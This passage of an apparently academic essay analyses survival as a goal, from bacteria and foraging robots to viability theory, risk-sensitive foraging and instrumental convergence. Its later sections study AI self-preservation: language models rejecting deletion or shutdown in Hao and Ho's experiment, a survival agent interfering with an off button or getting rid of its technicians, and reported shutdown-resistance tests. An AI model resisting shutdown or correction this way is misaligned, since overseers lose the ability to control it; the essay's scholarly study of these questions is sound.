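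Another triangle followed the walls, and the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicted its path much better than the assumption that it wanted to avoid them. An *E. coli* cell would probably be a similar case, or a borderline one like the thermostat, because a short rule about rising and falling concentrations describes its swimming well. The foraging robot would probably count as an agent if the observer saw it in enough different fields, since no short list of reactions would match its choices in all of them, but with one charging point and a clear path, it might look like a device.

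In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much a given utility function helps to predict a system's choices. They compare two predictions. The first treats every option as equally likely. The second assumes that the system pursues the utility function with whatever level of competence best fits its behaviour, and is otherwise as random as possible. For each decision, they calculate how much higher the natural logarithm of the probability given to the system's choice is, on average, under the second prediction than under the first. The score is the sum of these averages over all the decisions.

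In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes a goal has an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. (So would a mouse that always went away from it, unless one gives negative scores to systems that do worse than chance.)

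A candle scores 0 on this measure because it has only one option at each moment, so assuming it has a goal can't improve predictions of its behaviour. But the triviality problem returns if the utility function can refer to the system's own actions, because every system that acts predictably then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend defining the utility function over other variables, such as where the system ends up.

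The scores measure how much evidence there is for a goal, not how strongly a system pursues it. A bacterium that went toward sugar in 60% of its choices between two directions would score only 0.02 per choice. Over 1,000 choices it would score about 20, as much as a robot that made 29 perfect choices between two options. Easy goals produce little evidence. In one experiment with a simulated grid, behaviour that was optimal for a reward scored lower on that reward as the target area grew. A bacterium in a rich broth would therefore score low for survival, because it would survive almost whatever it did.

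The measure also does not reliably distinguish survival from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a target only through certain intermediate variables, and any utility function over the target or over those variables is allowed, the system scores at least as high on the variables as on the target. If swimming affects an *E. coli* cell's survival only through the sugar it takes in, the cell must score at least as high for sugar as for survival. The same problem arises with the robot if driving affects how long it works only through its battery charge and whether it ends up in a ditch. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a similar difficulty when they ask whether a mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger.

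For the robot, we can settle the matter by reading its program, which awards points for working and none for charge. We could also fit it with a solar panel that met all its energy needs and see whether it stopped visiting charging points. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, because a true goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change, while one that only happened to fit may not. The nearest thing to such a test for *E. coli* is Adler's work with mutants that could no longer feed on galactose but still swam toward it.

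## Whether a norm of persistence fixes a single utility function

Even if a biologist established that *E. coli* aims to keep going, we couldn't predict its behaviour without knowing how it trades one danger against another. The aim alone doesn't determine those trade-offs. Mathematicians, biologists and economists have defined it precisely in different ways, and which act is best depends on the definition.

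### Staying or crossing

Suppose the foraging robot is in a field where it has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. Plan A is to stay there. Plan B is to cross a ravine to a safer field. The crossing has a 10% chance of destroying the robot, but afterwards its chance of breaking down is only 0.5% per step.

The robot's chance of still working at step T is 0.99^T under plan A and 0.9 × 0.995^T under plan B. Plan B starts lower but falls more slowly, so it eventually overtakes plan A. Each row of the table is a reasonable way to make "persist" precise.

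| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of lasting 20 steps | 81.8% | 81.4% | A |
| Maximise the chance of lasting 21 steps | 80.97% | 81.01% | B |
| Maximise the expected number of further steps | 99 | 179.1 | B |
| Maximise the chance of lasting for ever | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Have at least an 85% chance of lasting 10 steps | 90.4% | 85.6% | Either |

The expected number of steps is the sum of the chances of reaching each future step, which is 0.99/0.01 = 99 for plan A and 0.9 × 0.995/0.005 ≈ 179 for plan B. Which plan is better also depends on how much weight later steps get. If each step counts for 3% less than the one before, plan B is still better, but at 5% less, plan A is better.

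The rule about lasting for ever sounds closest to "never cease to exist", but it gives the robot no guidance, because under any constant hazard the chance of surviving for ever is zero. The last rule accepts both plans, but a small change to it can exclude either one. Requiring an 85% chance of lasting 12 steps excludes plan B, and requiring an 80% chance of lasting 23 steps excludes plan A.

The rules agree on some choices. If a technician could cut the hazard in the first field to 0.9% without making anything else worse, none of the rules would rank that change below leaving the hazard alone, because the robot's chance of surviving to each step would be higher. In general, if one plan offers at least as good a chance as another of reaching each step, any utility function that never scores a longer life below a shorter one ranks the first plan at least as high. Economists call this relation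 between the plans first-order stochastic dominance. The norm therefore rules out pointless self-destruction, but it doesn't settle the choice between plans A and B, because neither dominates the other.

### Staying inside a region

Viability theory, a branch of mathematics, treats persistence as a constraint to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, by the theory's founder, Aubin (1982), contrasts it with optimal control theory, which assigns a cost to every possible course and selects the one with the lowest cost. Viability theory instead keeps every course that stays within set limits at all times.

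For example, suppose the robot's battery holds 10 units of charge, each step of driving uses one unit, and the nearest charging point is 3 steps away. With a full battery, the robot can drive anywhere as long as it keeps enough charge to get back. With 3 units left, it must drive straight to the charging point. With 2 units left, it still works, but it is outside its viability region because it can no longer reach the charging point.

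The theory thus gives each state a set of permitted actions, usually large in the middle of the region and small near the edge. Aubin explained that a system well inside the region can regulate itself in any of the available ways, so it can keep the one it already uses. It needs to change only when it reaches the edge and is heading outward. It must then find another way of regulating itself or enlarge the region, and if it can do neither, it dies.

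This describes a bacterium better than optimal control does. According to Aubin, optimal control assumes a decision-maker who has information about the future and makes decisions once and for all at the start. A system that only stays inside its region needs none of these. It also has no reason to leave a tolerable place for a better one, whereas an agent that maximised its expected number of steps would cross the ravine at once.

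An observer could still mistake a system that only stays within its limits for one that maximises its margin of safety, for the same reason as with the droplets in the pond. Aubin pointed out that systems are more robust the further they are from the edge, so after a while only the courses that stayed furthest from it remain, and the survivors look as though they had been maximising that margin.

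### Rewriting the constraint as a utility function

Someone who thinks persistence is a final goal like any other can reply that a constraint is only a utility function with two values. *Risque et durabilité* (De Lara, Martinet and Doyen, 2010) works out what this involves. It gives two ways to rewrite a sustainability constraint, such as the requirement that a fish stock never fall below some level.

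- Count the steps at which the system breaks the constraint, and make that number as small as possible.
- Score a course 1 if it never breaks the constraint and 0 if it ever does, and make the score as high as possible.

When chance plays no part, both versions identify the same viability region, which De Lara and colleagues call the viability kernel. A starting state belongs to it if the lowest possible count is 0, or equivalently if the highest possible all-or-nothing score is 1. Both versions are also as permissive as the constraint, because all the courses that satisfy it tie for first place. Outside the region, only the count distinguishes a brief failure from a long one.

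The two versions can also conflict when there is risk. If the robot breaks down for good, it fails the constraint at every later step. Over the next 30 steps, it can expect 4.2 failed steps under plan A and 5.0 under plan B, so plan A is better by the count. But its chance of getting through all 30 steps is 74.0% under plan A and 77.4% under plan B, so plan B is better by the all-or-nothing score. The two versions rank the plans in these opposite orders for every period from 21 to 43 steps. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which counts the steps on which its code is intact, would therefore take plan B only if its horizon was at least 44 steps.

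Both versions are coherent. De Lara and colleagues show that the best all-or-nothing policy is consistent over time, meaning that if an agent adopts a rule today for tomorrow, it will still choose that rule tomorrow. Discounted expected utility, the usual criterion in economics, has the same property.

Under risk, though, the all-or-nothing version is much less permissive than the original constraint. Its expected score is the probability of staying viable throughout, so it ranks a plan with an 81.01% chance above one with 80.97%. To restore the tolerance, De Lara and colleagues also consider a confidence level, under which any plan is acceptable if its probability of staying viable is high enough, as in the table's 85% rule.

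But a robot that follows a rule like that doesn't maximise expected utility. It prefers a plan with a 90% chance of survival to one with a 50% chance. Now suppose a coin is tossed first, and the robot is destroyed if the coin lands tails. The chances fall to 45% and 25%, and the robot is indifferent between the plans because both are below 85%. This violates the independence condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which requires the robot to still prefer the first plan. Turning the norm into an expected-utility goal therefore means giving up its tolerance of risk and adding a finer ranking than the norm contained.

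### Foraging to survive the night

Maximising the chance of staying above a threshold can require large gambles. De Lara and colleagues quote an example from Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, in which someone at a casino has $1,000 and needs $10,000 by morning. Any smaller sum is worthless for this purpose, so the person should gamble everything if necessary.

Biologists have applied similar reasoning to a small bird in winter, which must have enough energy stored at dusk to survive the night. In 1981 David Stephens turned this into the energy-budget rule, which Autzen (2023), in *The two faces of risk*, states as follows. The bird has reserves x₀, a time T left to feed, and two sources of food that both yield μ per unit of time on average. It needs more than x_c at dusk. To maximise its chance of surviving the night, it should choose the less variable source if and only if

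x₀ + μT > x_c

For example, suppose the bird needs more than 10 units to survive, and can either take a sure 5 units or gamble on an equal chance of 0 or 10. If it has 6 units, the sure option takes it to 11 and it survives, while the gamble gives it only a 1/2 chance. If it has 3 units, the sure option leaves it at 8 and it dies, so it should gamble. Autzen points out that the hungry bird seeks risk in the economists' sense, because it prefers the more variable source, but avoids risk in the everyday sense, because it reduces its chance of dying.

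The rule is testable because it defines "survive" precisely, with a deadline and a threshold. Thomas Caraco had already found the pattern it predicts in experiments with yellow-eyed juncos, published the year before. According to *Irrational risk aversion in an ant*, the birds preferred the steady feeder when they had plenty of energy and the variable one when they were short of it.

In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) trained lizards to associate one colour of dish with two mealworms and another with an equal chance of none or four. They then offered each lizard the choice up to 28 times with the contents hidden. Lizards that could feed every day chose the constant dish 9.9 times on average and the variable dish 7.3 times. Lizards that went 48 hours without food between test days chose the constant dish 7.5 times on average and the variable dish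 10 times.

This fits the rule, but the researchers did not measure the lizards' energy budgets directly. The rule predicts gambling when the safe option would leave an animal below what it needs to survive, and going without food for two days doesn't necessarily put a lizard in that position.

Other animals do the opposite. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice chose a safe and a risky source of sugar equally often, but mice deprived of food or water avoided the risky one. *A marker of biological ageing predicts adult risk preference in European starlings* calls the overall support for the rule weak. Autzen cites a 2013 review by Alex Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden that found most studies don't show the predicted switch.

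The weak record has several possible explanations. Kacelnik and El Mouden suggest that animals don't know the probabilities, though the rule assumes they do. The rule may also be too crude. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* attributes to Lim and colleagues a revised version in which an animal with very large or very small reserves should hardly care which option it takes, because it will almost certainly live or almost certainly die either way. Or the animals may not be maximising their chance of surviving the night. The failures count against one version of the survival goal. A defender can propose another, but the next experiment can test it only if it is specified beforehand.

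### Ruin as something to minimise

Economists and actuaries also define financial survival in a range of ways. One common objective is to minimise the probability of "lifetime ruin", or running out of money before dying. Another is to maximise enjoyment from spending. *Correspondence between Lifetime Minimum Wealth and Utility of Consumption* finds that the two can lead to the same investments. When people spend a fixed proportion of their wealth, someone who minimises the probability of ruin invests like someone who maximises the expected utility of spending, if that utility is a power function. An observer who saw only these investments couldn't tell which objective the investor had.

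Small changes to the definition of ruin also change the best strategy. Under *Parisian* ruin, people are ruined only if they stay in debt past a random deadline. According to *Minimizing the Probability of Lifetime Exponential Parisian Ruin* (2021), someone who is in debt and wants to avoid this kind of ruin should borrow more heavily to invest than someone minimising ordinary lifetime ruin. As the deadlines get longer, the best strategy approaches that of a person who minimises the expected time spent in debt. Organisms similarly have some limits they can't cross even briefly and others they can cross for a while, as when they go without oxygen.

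A third approach is to maximise something else while limiting the probability of ruin. In *Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint* (2012), the investor maximises the utility of spending but may not exceed a given chance of lifetime ruin. Under suitable conditions, replacing the limit with a penalty for ruin produces the same behaviour. The penalty works like a utility for being dead, which supports the view that a constraint is just another preference. But the proof fixes the investor's initial wealth, and an investor who starts with a different amount may need a different penalty, so a single number for ruin needn't reproduce the constraint in every situation.

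People may also give survival more weight than their other goals justify. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment* (Oprea, 2014), people withdrew earnings from a cash reserve that rose and fell at random, and they risked bankruptcy if they withdrew too much. When maximising profit meant accepting a high chance of bankruptcy, they persistently kept too much cash in reserve, apparently to improve their odds of survival. In the paper's supplement, Oprea showed that ordinary risk aversion can't explain this, because hoarding made their earnings more variable. They seem to have treated survival as more than a means to profit, although the experiment doesn't show whether they valued it for its own sake or were following a habit that serves people well elsewhere.

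### What has to continue

All of these rules assume that we can tell whether the system still exists. Suppose a robot can repair itself. A technician might install a different program that maintains the body equally well, or start an exact copy elsewhere and then destroy the original. Or the robot might build an improved successor and then wear out. Whether the robot survives in each case depends on what has to continue for it to count as the same system.

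| What has to continue | New program | Exact copy, original destroyed | Improved successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original code in the original body | Ends | Ends | Ends |
| The same organisation, maintained without a break | Continues | Ends | Ends |
| An exact copy, anywhere | Ends | Continues | Ends |
| A lineage | Continues | Continues | Continues |

The standard in each row would make the robot resist a different set of events. Ring and Orseau gave their survival agent the first standard.

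Philosophers have long discussed the second event. Derek Parfit imagined a teletransporter that scans a traveller's body, destroys it, and builds a replica on Mars. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) recounts his argument that every criterion for whether the replica is the same person has flaws, and his conclusion that personal identity "is not what matters". For Parfit, psychological continuity and connectedness matter instead, and a person could have this relation to more than one replica.

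If Parfit is right, an agent that wants to continue must also have a view about how the number of survivors matters. Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of surviving alone. It can instead share its supplies with an exact copy, which gives each an independent 70% chance. Copying then gives a 91% chance that at least one survives and an average of 1.4 survivors. If each had a 60% chance, copying would give an 84% chance that at least one survives and an average of 1.2 survivors. A robot that cares only about the original should refuse to copy in both cases, and one that wants as many survivors as possible should copy in both. One that wants at least one survivor should copy only in the first case.

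Biologists have compared an organism's own survival with the number of its offspring in the same way. Autzen describes two 1991 models by John McNamara and colleagues, in which an animal chooses between steady and variable sources of food with the same average energy gain. One animal minimises its chance of starving, and the other maximises its lifetime reproduction. When the average gain is negative, the first animal takes the steady source if its reserves are high and may switch to the variable one if they are low, while the second always takes the variable source. When the average gain is positive, the first always takes the steady source, but the second takes the variable one once it has good reserves, because it needs to reach the threshold for reproducing before something else kills it.

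The question arises in practice with language models, because one model can run on many machines at once. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) suggests that a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for self-preservation might try to preserve the instance running for the user, or only that instance's state so that someone could restore it later.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested the effect of such conceptions. They trained five open-weight models to describe themselves in one of five ways: as their weights (the numbers learned in training), a running instance, a family of models, a goal, or a set of preferences. The training text contained no preferences or intentions. They asked each version to approve or reject various changes. On average, versions trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage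 points more often than the untrained models did. Versions trained to identify with a running instance rejected its termination 52 points more often.

The results differed again when Hao and Ho proposed to shut a model down and give its work to a replacement. The versions that identified with their weights approved 74% of the time if the replacement was identical, but 18% if it was an unrelated model. Those that identified with a running instance approved 11% and 5% of the time, respectively, since that instance would end either way. These were multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, so they may not predict what the models would do. But they show that changing what "I" refers to can change which acts a system treats as a threat.

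### An unknown goal or no particular goal

One possible conclusion is that a system subject only to the norm of persistence has no particular survival utility function, because the norm doesn't single one out. Another is that the system does have a particular survival utility function, but we don't know which.

The second conclusion clearly fits the foraging robot better, because its programmer had to choose a scoring rule and a horizon, and anyone who reads the program can find them. The first conclusion fits Barandiaran and Egbert's simulated metabolism before it could move, because a system that makes no choices can't favour 20 steps over 21.

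It is harder to tell whether a real organism has a particular goal. If an animal's choices in many dangerous situations all fitted one rule for trading off risks, that would be good evidence that it had one. Tests of the energy-budget rule haven't found such a pattern, but they can't rule one out.

Small improvements would provide a better test. Suppose an animal chooses each of two options like plans A and B equally often. If it has a utility function that scores them equally, making plan A slightly less hazardous should tip it toward A. If it doesn't rank the two, the same change might leave it undecided, even though it would choose the improved plan A over the original. Its preferences would then be incomplete, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would not give it a utility function. Real choices are noisy, so an experimenter would need many trials to tell the two cases apart.

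An organism can have survival as a goal in the ordinary sense even if the norm of persistence leaves its utility function underdetermined. People who want to stay healthy rarely have an exact rate at which they would trade mobility for years of life, yet we still say that health is one of their goals. But underdetermination counts against inferring a utility function directly from the norm. If an agent has a definite way of trading off dangers, it must have come from something besides the norm. In the robot's case it came from a programmer, and in an animal it probably came from natural selection.

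## Which instrumental drives follow from a survival goal

Suppose a system has survival as its final goal, as the foraging robot does and the bacterium might. Instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals, so it doesn't settle what this one requires. Since we know the goal, we can use ordinary means-end reasoning instead. Apart from self-preservation, which is already the final goal, each drive on the usual list follows only if it improves the agent's chances of surviving.

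### Unknown goals and known goals

Much of the recent criticism of instrumental convergence concerns agents whose goals we don't know. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. Every way the world could turn out has the same expected appeal to her, and how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about how much she likes another. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer either one. Gallow does find three biases in more complicated choices:

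- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected utility that averages over all of them, so it is rarely the best or the worst option.
- She tends to keep her desires.
- She tends to choose acts that lead to more choices later.

In "Instrumental Divergence", Gallow finds no bias toward self-preservation, acquiring resources or self-improvement in Sia, an agent whose desires are chosen at random. He illustrates the point about self-preservation with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, Sia will probably play.

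A survival agent would take the safe option every time. It values choices only when they help it last, and it doesn't value certainty for its own sake, since it would take a 90% chance of surviving over certain death. Gallow also allows that Sia might dislike the means to her ends. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she might not want to stop and gather resources. A survival agent that counts only the steps it survives has no such dislike, so Gallow's doubts don't apply to it where they depend on not knowing what Sia wants.

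Gallow's point that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing still applies. He says that a billion dollars might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he would rather have the time it would take. Similarly, a survival agent has to weigh how useful a resource would be against the risk that getting it poses to its survival.

### How much is enough

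Suppose the foraging robot sets out with R units of charge. At each step it gains a unit with probability 55% or loses one with probability 45%, and if it reaches zero, nobody will come to recharge it. Let x be the chance that its reserves ever fall one unit below their present level. They can fall at the next step, or they can rise first and later fall by two:

x = 0.45 + 0.55x²

The equation has two solutions, 1 and 9/11, and the smaller one is correct because the reserves tend to grow. To reach zero from R units, the reserves have to fall by one unit R times, so the chance of ever running out is (9/11)^R. This is 13.4% with 10 units, 1.8% with 20 and 0.24% with 30. Because the hazard shrinks as the reserves grow, this robot has a real chance of lasting for ever, which it would not have under a constant hazard.

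Suppose the robot can gather extra units before it sets out. If gathering them has no drawback and the robot wants the lowest possible chance of ruin, it will always take another, because (9/11)^R never reaches zero. This is the best case for the claim that a survival agent would gather resources without limit. But each unit helps less than the one before, and the 31st lowers the chance of ruin by only 0.04 percentage points.

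If gathering each unit carries a 0.1% risk of death, the robot stops at 26 units. The 26th unit lowers its chance of ruin by about 0.12 percentage points, which is more than the risk of gathering it, but the 27th would lower it by slightly less than that risk. Cutting the risk to 0.01% per unit raises the stopping point only to 38.

| What the robot wants | Risk of death per unit gathered | Stops at |
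|---|---|---|
| The lowest chance of ever running out | None | Never |
| The lowest chance of ever running out | 0.01% | 38 units |
| The lowest chance of ever running out | 0.1% | 26 units |
| A chance of running out of at most 2% | None | 20 units |
| The lowest chance of running out in the next 10 steps | None | 11 units |

The last two robots stop charging even though taking more charge has no downside, one because it accepts a small risk and the other because it can't lose 11 units in 10 steps. As with the rival definitions of persistence, we can't tell from the word "survival" alone which robot we have.

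The figures also depend on the dangers the robot faces. It never loses more than one unit at a time, so a moderate reserve protects it well. If rare disasters could destroy a large part of its reserves, its chance of ruin might instead be 1/R. At a 0.1% risk per unit, it would then stop at 32, which is not much higher. At 0.01%, it would gather 100. A survival agent would want far more resources in a world of occasional huge losses, provided that it could gather them safely.

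### Having resources and going after them

Sharadin's criticism depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. The usual account, according to Sharadin, is that an action promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline, and doing nothing is a poor one. If an applicant will get a job only by doing nothing, then doing nothing promotes the goal, yet it can't raise the probability above what doing nothing gives.

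The argument that most goals give an agent reason to gather resources is weaker for extreme amounts. Having extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but few agents face that choice. The more worrying behavior is gathering extreme amounts rather than moderate ones, and for many goals that doesn't help. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and the million would make it harder for someone to be middle class.

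Survival resembles the goal of buying gum for the robot that looks only 10 steps ahead, because it gains nothing from a twelfth unit. The robot that wants the lowest chance of ever running out always benefits from another unit if getting it has no drawback, so this part of the objection does not apply to it. Sharadin also argues that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended in this way. That matters for predicting the behaviour of an unknown agent, but not for one whose goal we have already specified.

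Even for open-ended goals, Sharadin distinguishes between having extreme resources and acting to acquire them. Trying to acquire extreme resources can be harder than trying to acquire modest ones, and can fail in worse ways. For example, the robot that stops at 26 units would be safer with 100, but not if it had to gather them. If someone gave it 26, it would gather no more at that level of risk. Sharadin makes a similar suggestion about guaranteeing every agent a basic income, though mainly to show how narrow the dangerous cases are.

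On another account of promotion, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal more closely. A robot with 20 units of charge doesn't match the description "still working" any better than one with 10, so on this account gathering charge might not promote survival at all. But the robot chooses by expected utility, which rises with its reserves whichever account philosophers accept, so this version of the objection doesn't change what the robot will do.

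### Foresight and self-improvement

A survival agent has a stronger reason to improve its odds at each step than to build up reserves. If better planning raised the robot's chance of gaining a unit at each step from 55% to 60%, its chance of ruin with 10 units would fall from 13.4% to 1.7%. Doubling its reserves to 20 units instead would lower the chance of ruin to 1.8%.

We can calculate the value of information in the same way. Suppose the robot has to cross a gap that may hide a deadly pit, and it can use one unit of its reserves to check for a pit first and go around if it finds one. With 10 units, it should check if the chance of a pit is above about 3.5%. With 20 units, losing one matters less, so it should check if the chance is above about 0.4%.

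Tarsney explains that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off, because the agent can always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway. But information usually isn't free. The survival agent that stops exploring is one example, since it can learn only by risking a step in which it would otherwise stay intact.

The same caution applies to self-improvement. A faulty upgrade could be fatal, and a survival agent can't make up for its own destruction with a better result elsewhere. It should upgrade when it expects the upgrade to reduce later dangers by more than the danger of upgrading. At 20 units the robot has only a 1.8% chance of running out, so it should refuse any upgrade with a 2% risk of destroying it, even one that would remove every later danger.

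### Threats and the people behind them

Bostrom and Omohundro expected advanced agents to deal with threats to themselves, and an agent whose only goal is survival seems especially likely to do so. Whether it does will depend on whether the source of the threat also helps it survive. Suppose that the foraging robot, left alone, has a 1% chance of breaking down for good at each step. Technicians who service the robot halve that chance, but at each step there is a 0.2% chance that they decide to scrap it. The robot can expect about 142 more steps with the technicians and 99 without them, so if it maximises its expected number of steps, it should keep them around.

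This changes if the robot learns to service itself as well as the technicians do. It could then expect 199 steps without them, and it should accept a risk of destruction of up to 28% to get rid of them. The robot's goal is the same in both cases, and it cooperated because it needed their help.

Tarsney treats survival, information and resources as forms of power, which he defines as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers every distribution the other offers and some more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the situation that gives it more power. If that situation extends the agent's range in every direction, any expected utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer it.

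The second result covers every goal, so it applies to a survival agent without requiring randomness. The first is less informative, because an agent with a known goal never loses by gaining free options but may not benefit either. For example, a free supply of paint would give the foraging robot more power in Tarsney's sense without improving its chance of surviving.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals are likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of power an agent could have over four possible outcomes. The agent could rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each.

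Suppose we know that the agent wants to survive. If it would survive in three of the four outcomes, it should rule out the deadly one, which makes survival certain, whereas raising the chance of one good outcome gives it only a 5/6 chance of surviving. If it would survive in only one outcome, it should raise the chance of that one, which gives it a 1/2 chance of surviving, compared with 1/3 if it ruled out a deadly outcome. Knowing the goal therefore lets us rank the two kinds of power, but the ranking depends on how dangerous the agent's situation is.

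The argument about power is strongest when an agent might gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney points out that such power would tempt most expected utility maximisers unless their prospects were already good or the attempt had serious downsides. A robot with 20 units has good prospects because its chance of running out is only 1.8%. It would accept at most a 1.8% risk of death to gain perfect safety, whereas with 10 units it would accept up to 13.4%.

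A robot that maximizes the number of steps it expects to survive under a constant hazard would take much greater risks. With a 1% hazard per step it can expect 99 more steps, and with a 0.1% hazard, 999. It should therefore accept a 90% risk of immediate destruction for a power that would cut its hazard from 1% to 0.1%. A survival agent can be very cautious or take extreme risks, depending on whether its utility has an upper limit and is already close to it.

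### Keeping the goal of surviving

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In a simple case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires, in which case she will certainly choose the first prize. She might care about whether her desires changed as well as which prize she gets, so there are three possible outcomes. Keeping her desires lets her choose between two of these outcomes instead of getting only the third. If the appeal of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires.

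Whether a survival agent has a reason to keep its goal depends on what its successor would do. Suppose technicians offer to change the foraging robot's goal from maximizing its working steps to collecting pebbles. The new robot would still protect itself, because a broken robot collects no pebbles, but it would also take some risks to collect more. If this raised its risk of breaking from 1% to 1.25% per step, its expected number of further steps would fall from 99 to 79. The present robot therefore has a reason to keep its goal, because the change would shorten its expected survival by 20 steps.

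The reason can easily be outweighed. If there is a 50% chance that the technicians will scrap a robot that refuses to have its goal changed, refusing is worth 49.5 steps and accepting is worth 79. The robot should therefore accept, giving up its survival goal in order to survive. Ring and Orseau's survival agent can't make this trade, because a change to its code counts as its death.

A more radical objection is that rationality never requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler start from the rule that an agent must take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and on the second day no longer cares about the wall. She worked toward the goal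 while she had it, and the rule didn't require her to finish the wall after she lost it, so on this view she was never irrational.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper objected that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall at that moment and keeping the goal was a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues answer that keeping a goal is a special kind of means, because an agent that fails to achieve a goal by abandoning it no longer has that goal when it fails.

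This answer seems to excuse too much when the goal is survival. If an agent that wants to survive lets itself be destroyed, it also fails only once it no longer has the goal, because it no longer exists. If the timing of the failure excuses Marian, it should also excuse a survival agent that drives into a ditch for no reason. Southan and colleagues could reply that the agent gave up its life, whereas Marian gave up only a goal. But their explanation of why goals are special depends on when the failure happens, which is the same in both cases.

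The objection also concerns what rationality requires, which is different from what a particular agent will do. In the discussion, Southan granted that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons. An agent that scores the future with its present utility function, as Ring and Orseau's does, will count the loss of its goal as bad if the loss shortens its life, whether or not rationality requires this. An agent that scored each future step by whatever goal it would have at the time might instead want to give itself a very easy goal, so having a survival goal wouldn't lead it to keep that goal.

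### Preventing shutdown

The best-known test of these arguments involves an off switch. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

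In the main theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. The theorem has six conditions:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect.
4. It is indifferent when probability moves between two prospects that it likes equally.
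5. It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards from them.
6. It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably act to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed.

A survival agent that counts its working steps meets all six conditions. It meets the last because it scores two histories equally if it works for equally long in both, regardless of what it did to the button. Suppose the foraging robot expects 99 more steps if nobody presses the button and none if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it interferes. Its expected number of steps is therefore 49.5 if it leaves the button alone and 89.1 if it interferes. The robot would interfere as long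 as wear from the effort took away fewer than 44 of its 99 steps.

The theorem doesn't imply that a survival agent will always resist being switched off. If the technicians use the button to switch the robot off for a short repair that adds years to its working life, the robot should press the button itself. An agent that cared only whether its code was intact, not whether it was running, might have no preference about the button.

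Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that results like this don't show that an agent about to cause a catastrophe would be hard to shut down. He accepts the first five conditions for the sake of argument and asks what happens when people have told the agent to stop. He compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something disgusting. The dog would prefer to eat it, but when his owner tells him to drop it, he prefers to drop it.

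A shutdown request could make an AI want to shut down for two reasons. First, the request is evidence that something will go badly wrong if the AI continues, and the AI may want to avoid that. This is compatible with all six conditions. Second, the AI may care about respecting people's wishes. It then isn't indifferent between obeying a request and evading one, so the sixth condition fails.

Neither reason applies much to a pure survival agent, which doesn't care about people's wishes and heeds a warning only if the danger threatens it too. If the technicians tell the robot that its battery is about to catch fire, it will shut down. If they tell it that it is about to run over a child, the warning gives it no reason to stop, and may give it more reason to disable the button, because they are now more likely to press it. Thorstad also objects that agents may have many final goals, some of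 which conflict with self-preservation, but this doesn't apply to an agent whose only final goal is survival. He is denying that real agents are like this, which bears on whether anyone will build a survival agent, not on what one would do.

He also reports evidence about current AI systems. After the shutdown tests described earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models that they were to shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. The models stopped resisting. An agent whose main goal was its own survival should have resisted at least as much after being told this. The result fits Chin's explanation that the models were trying to finish their maths problems.

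### Agents that don't want to last

Thornley's theorem also suggests avoiding the problem by building an agent that doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried to do this by training simple agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. These agents are the reverse of a survival agent that counts its steps, which has preferences only between histories of different lengths.

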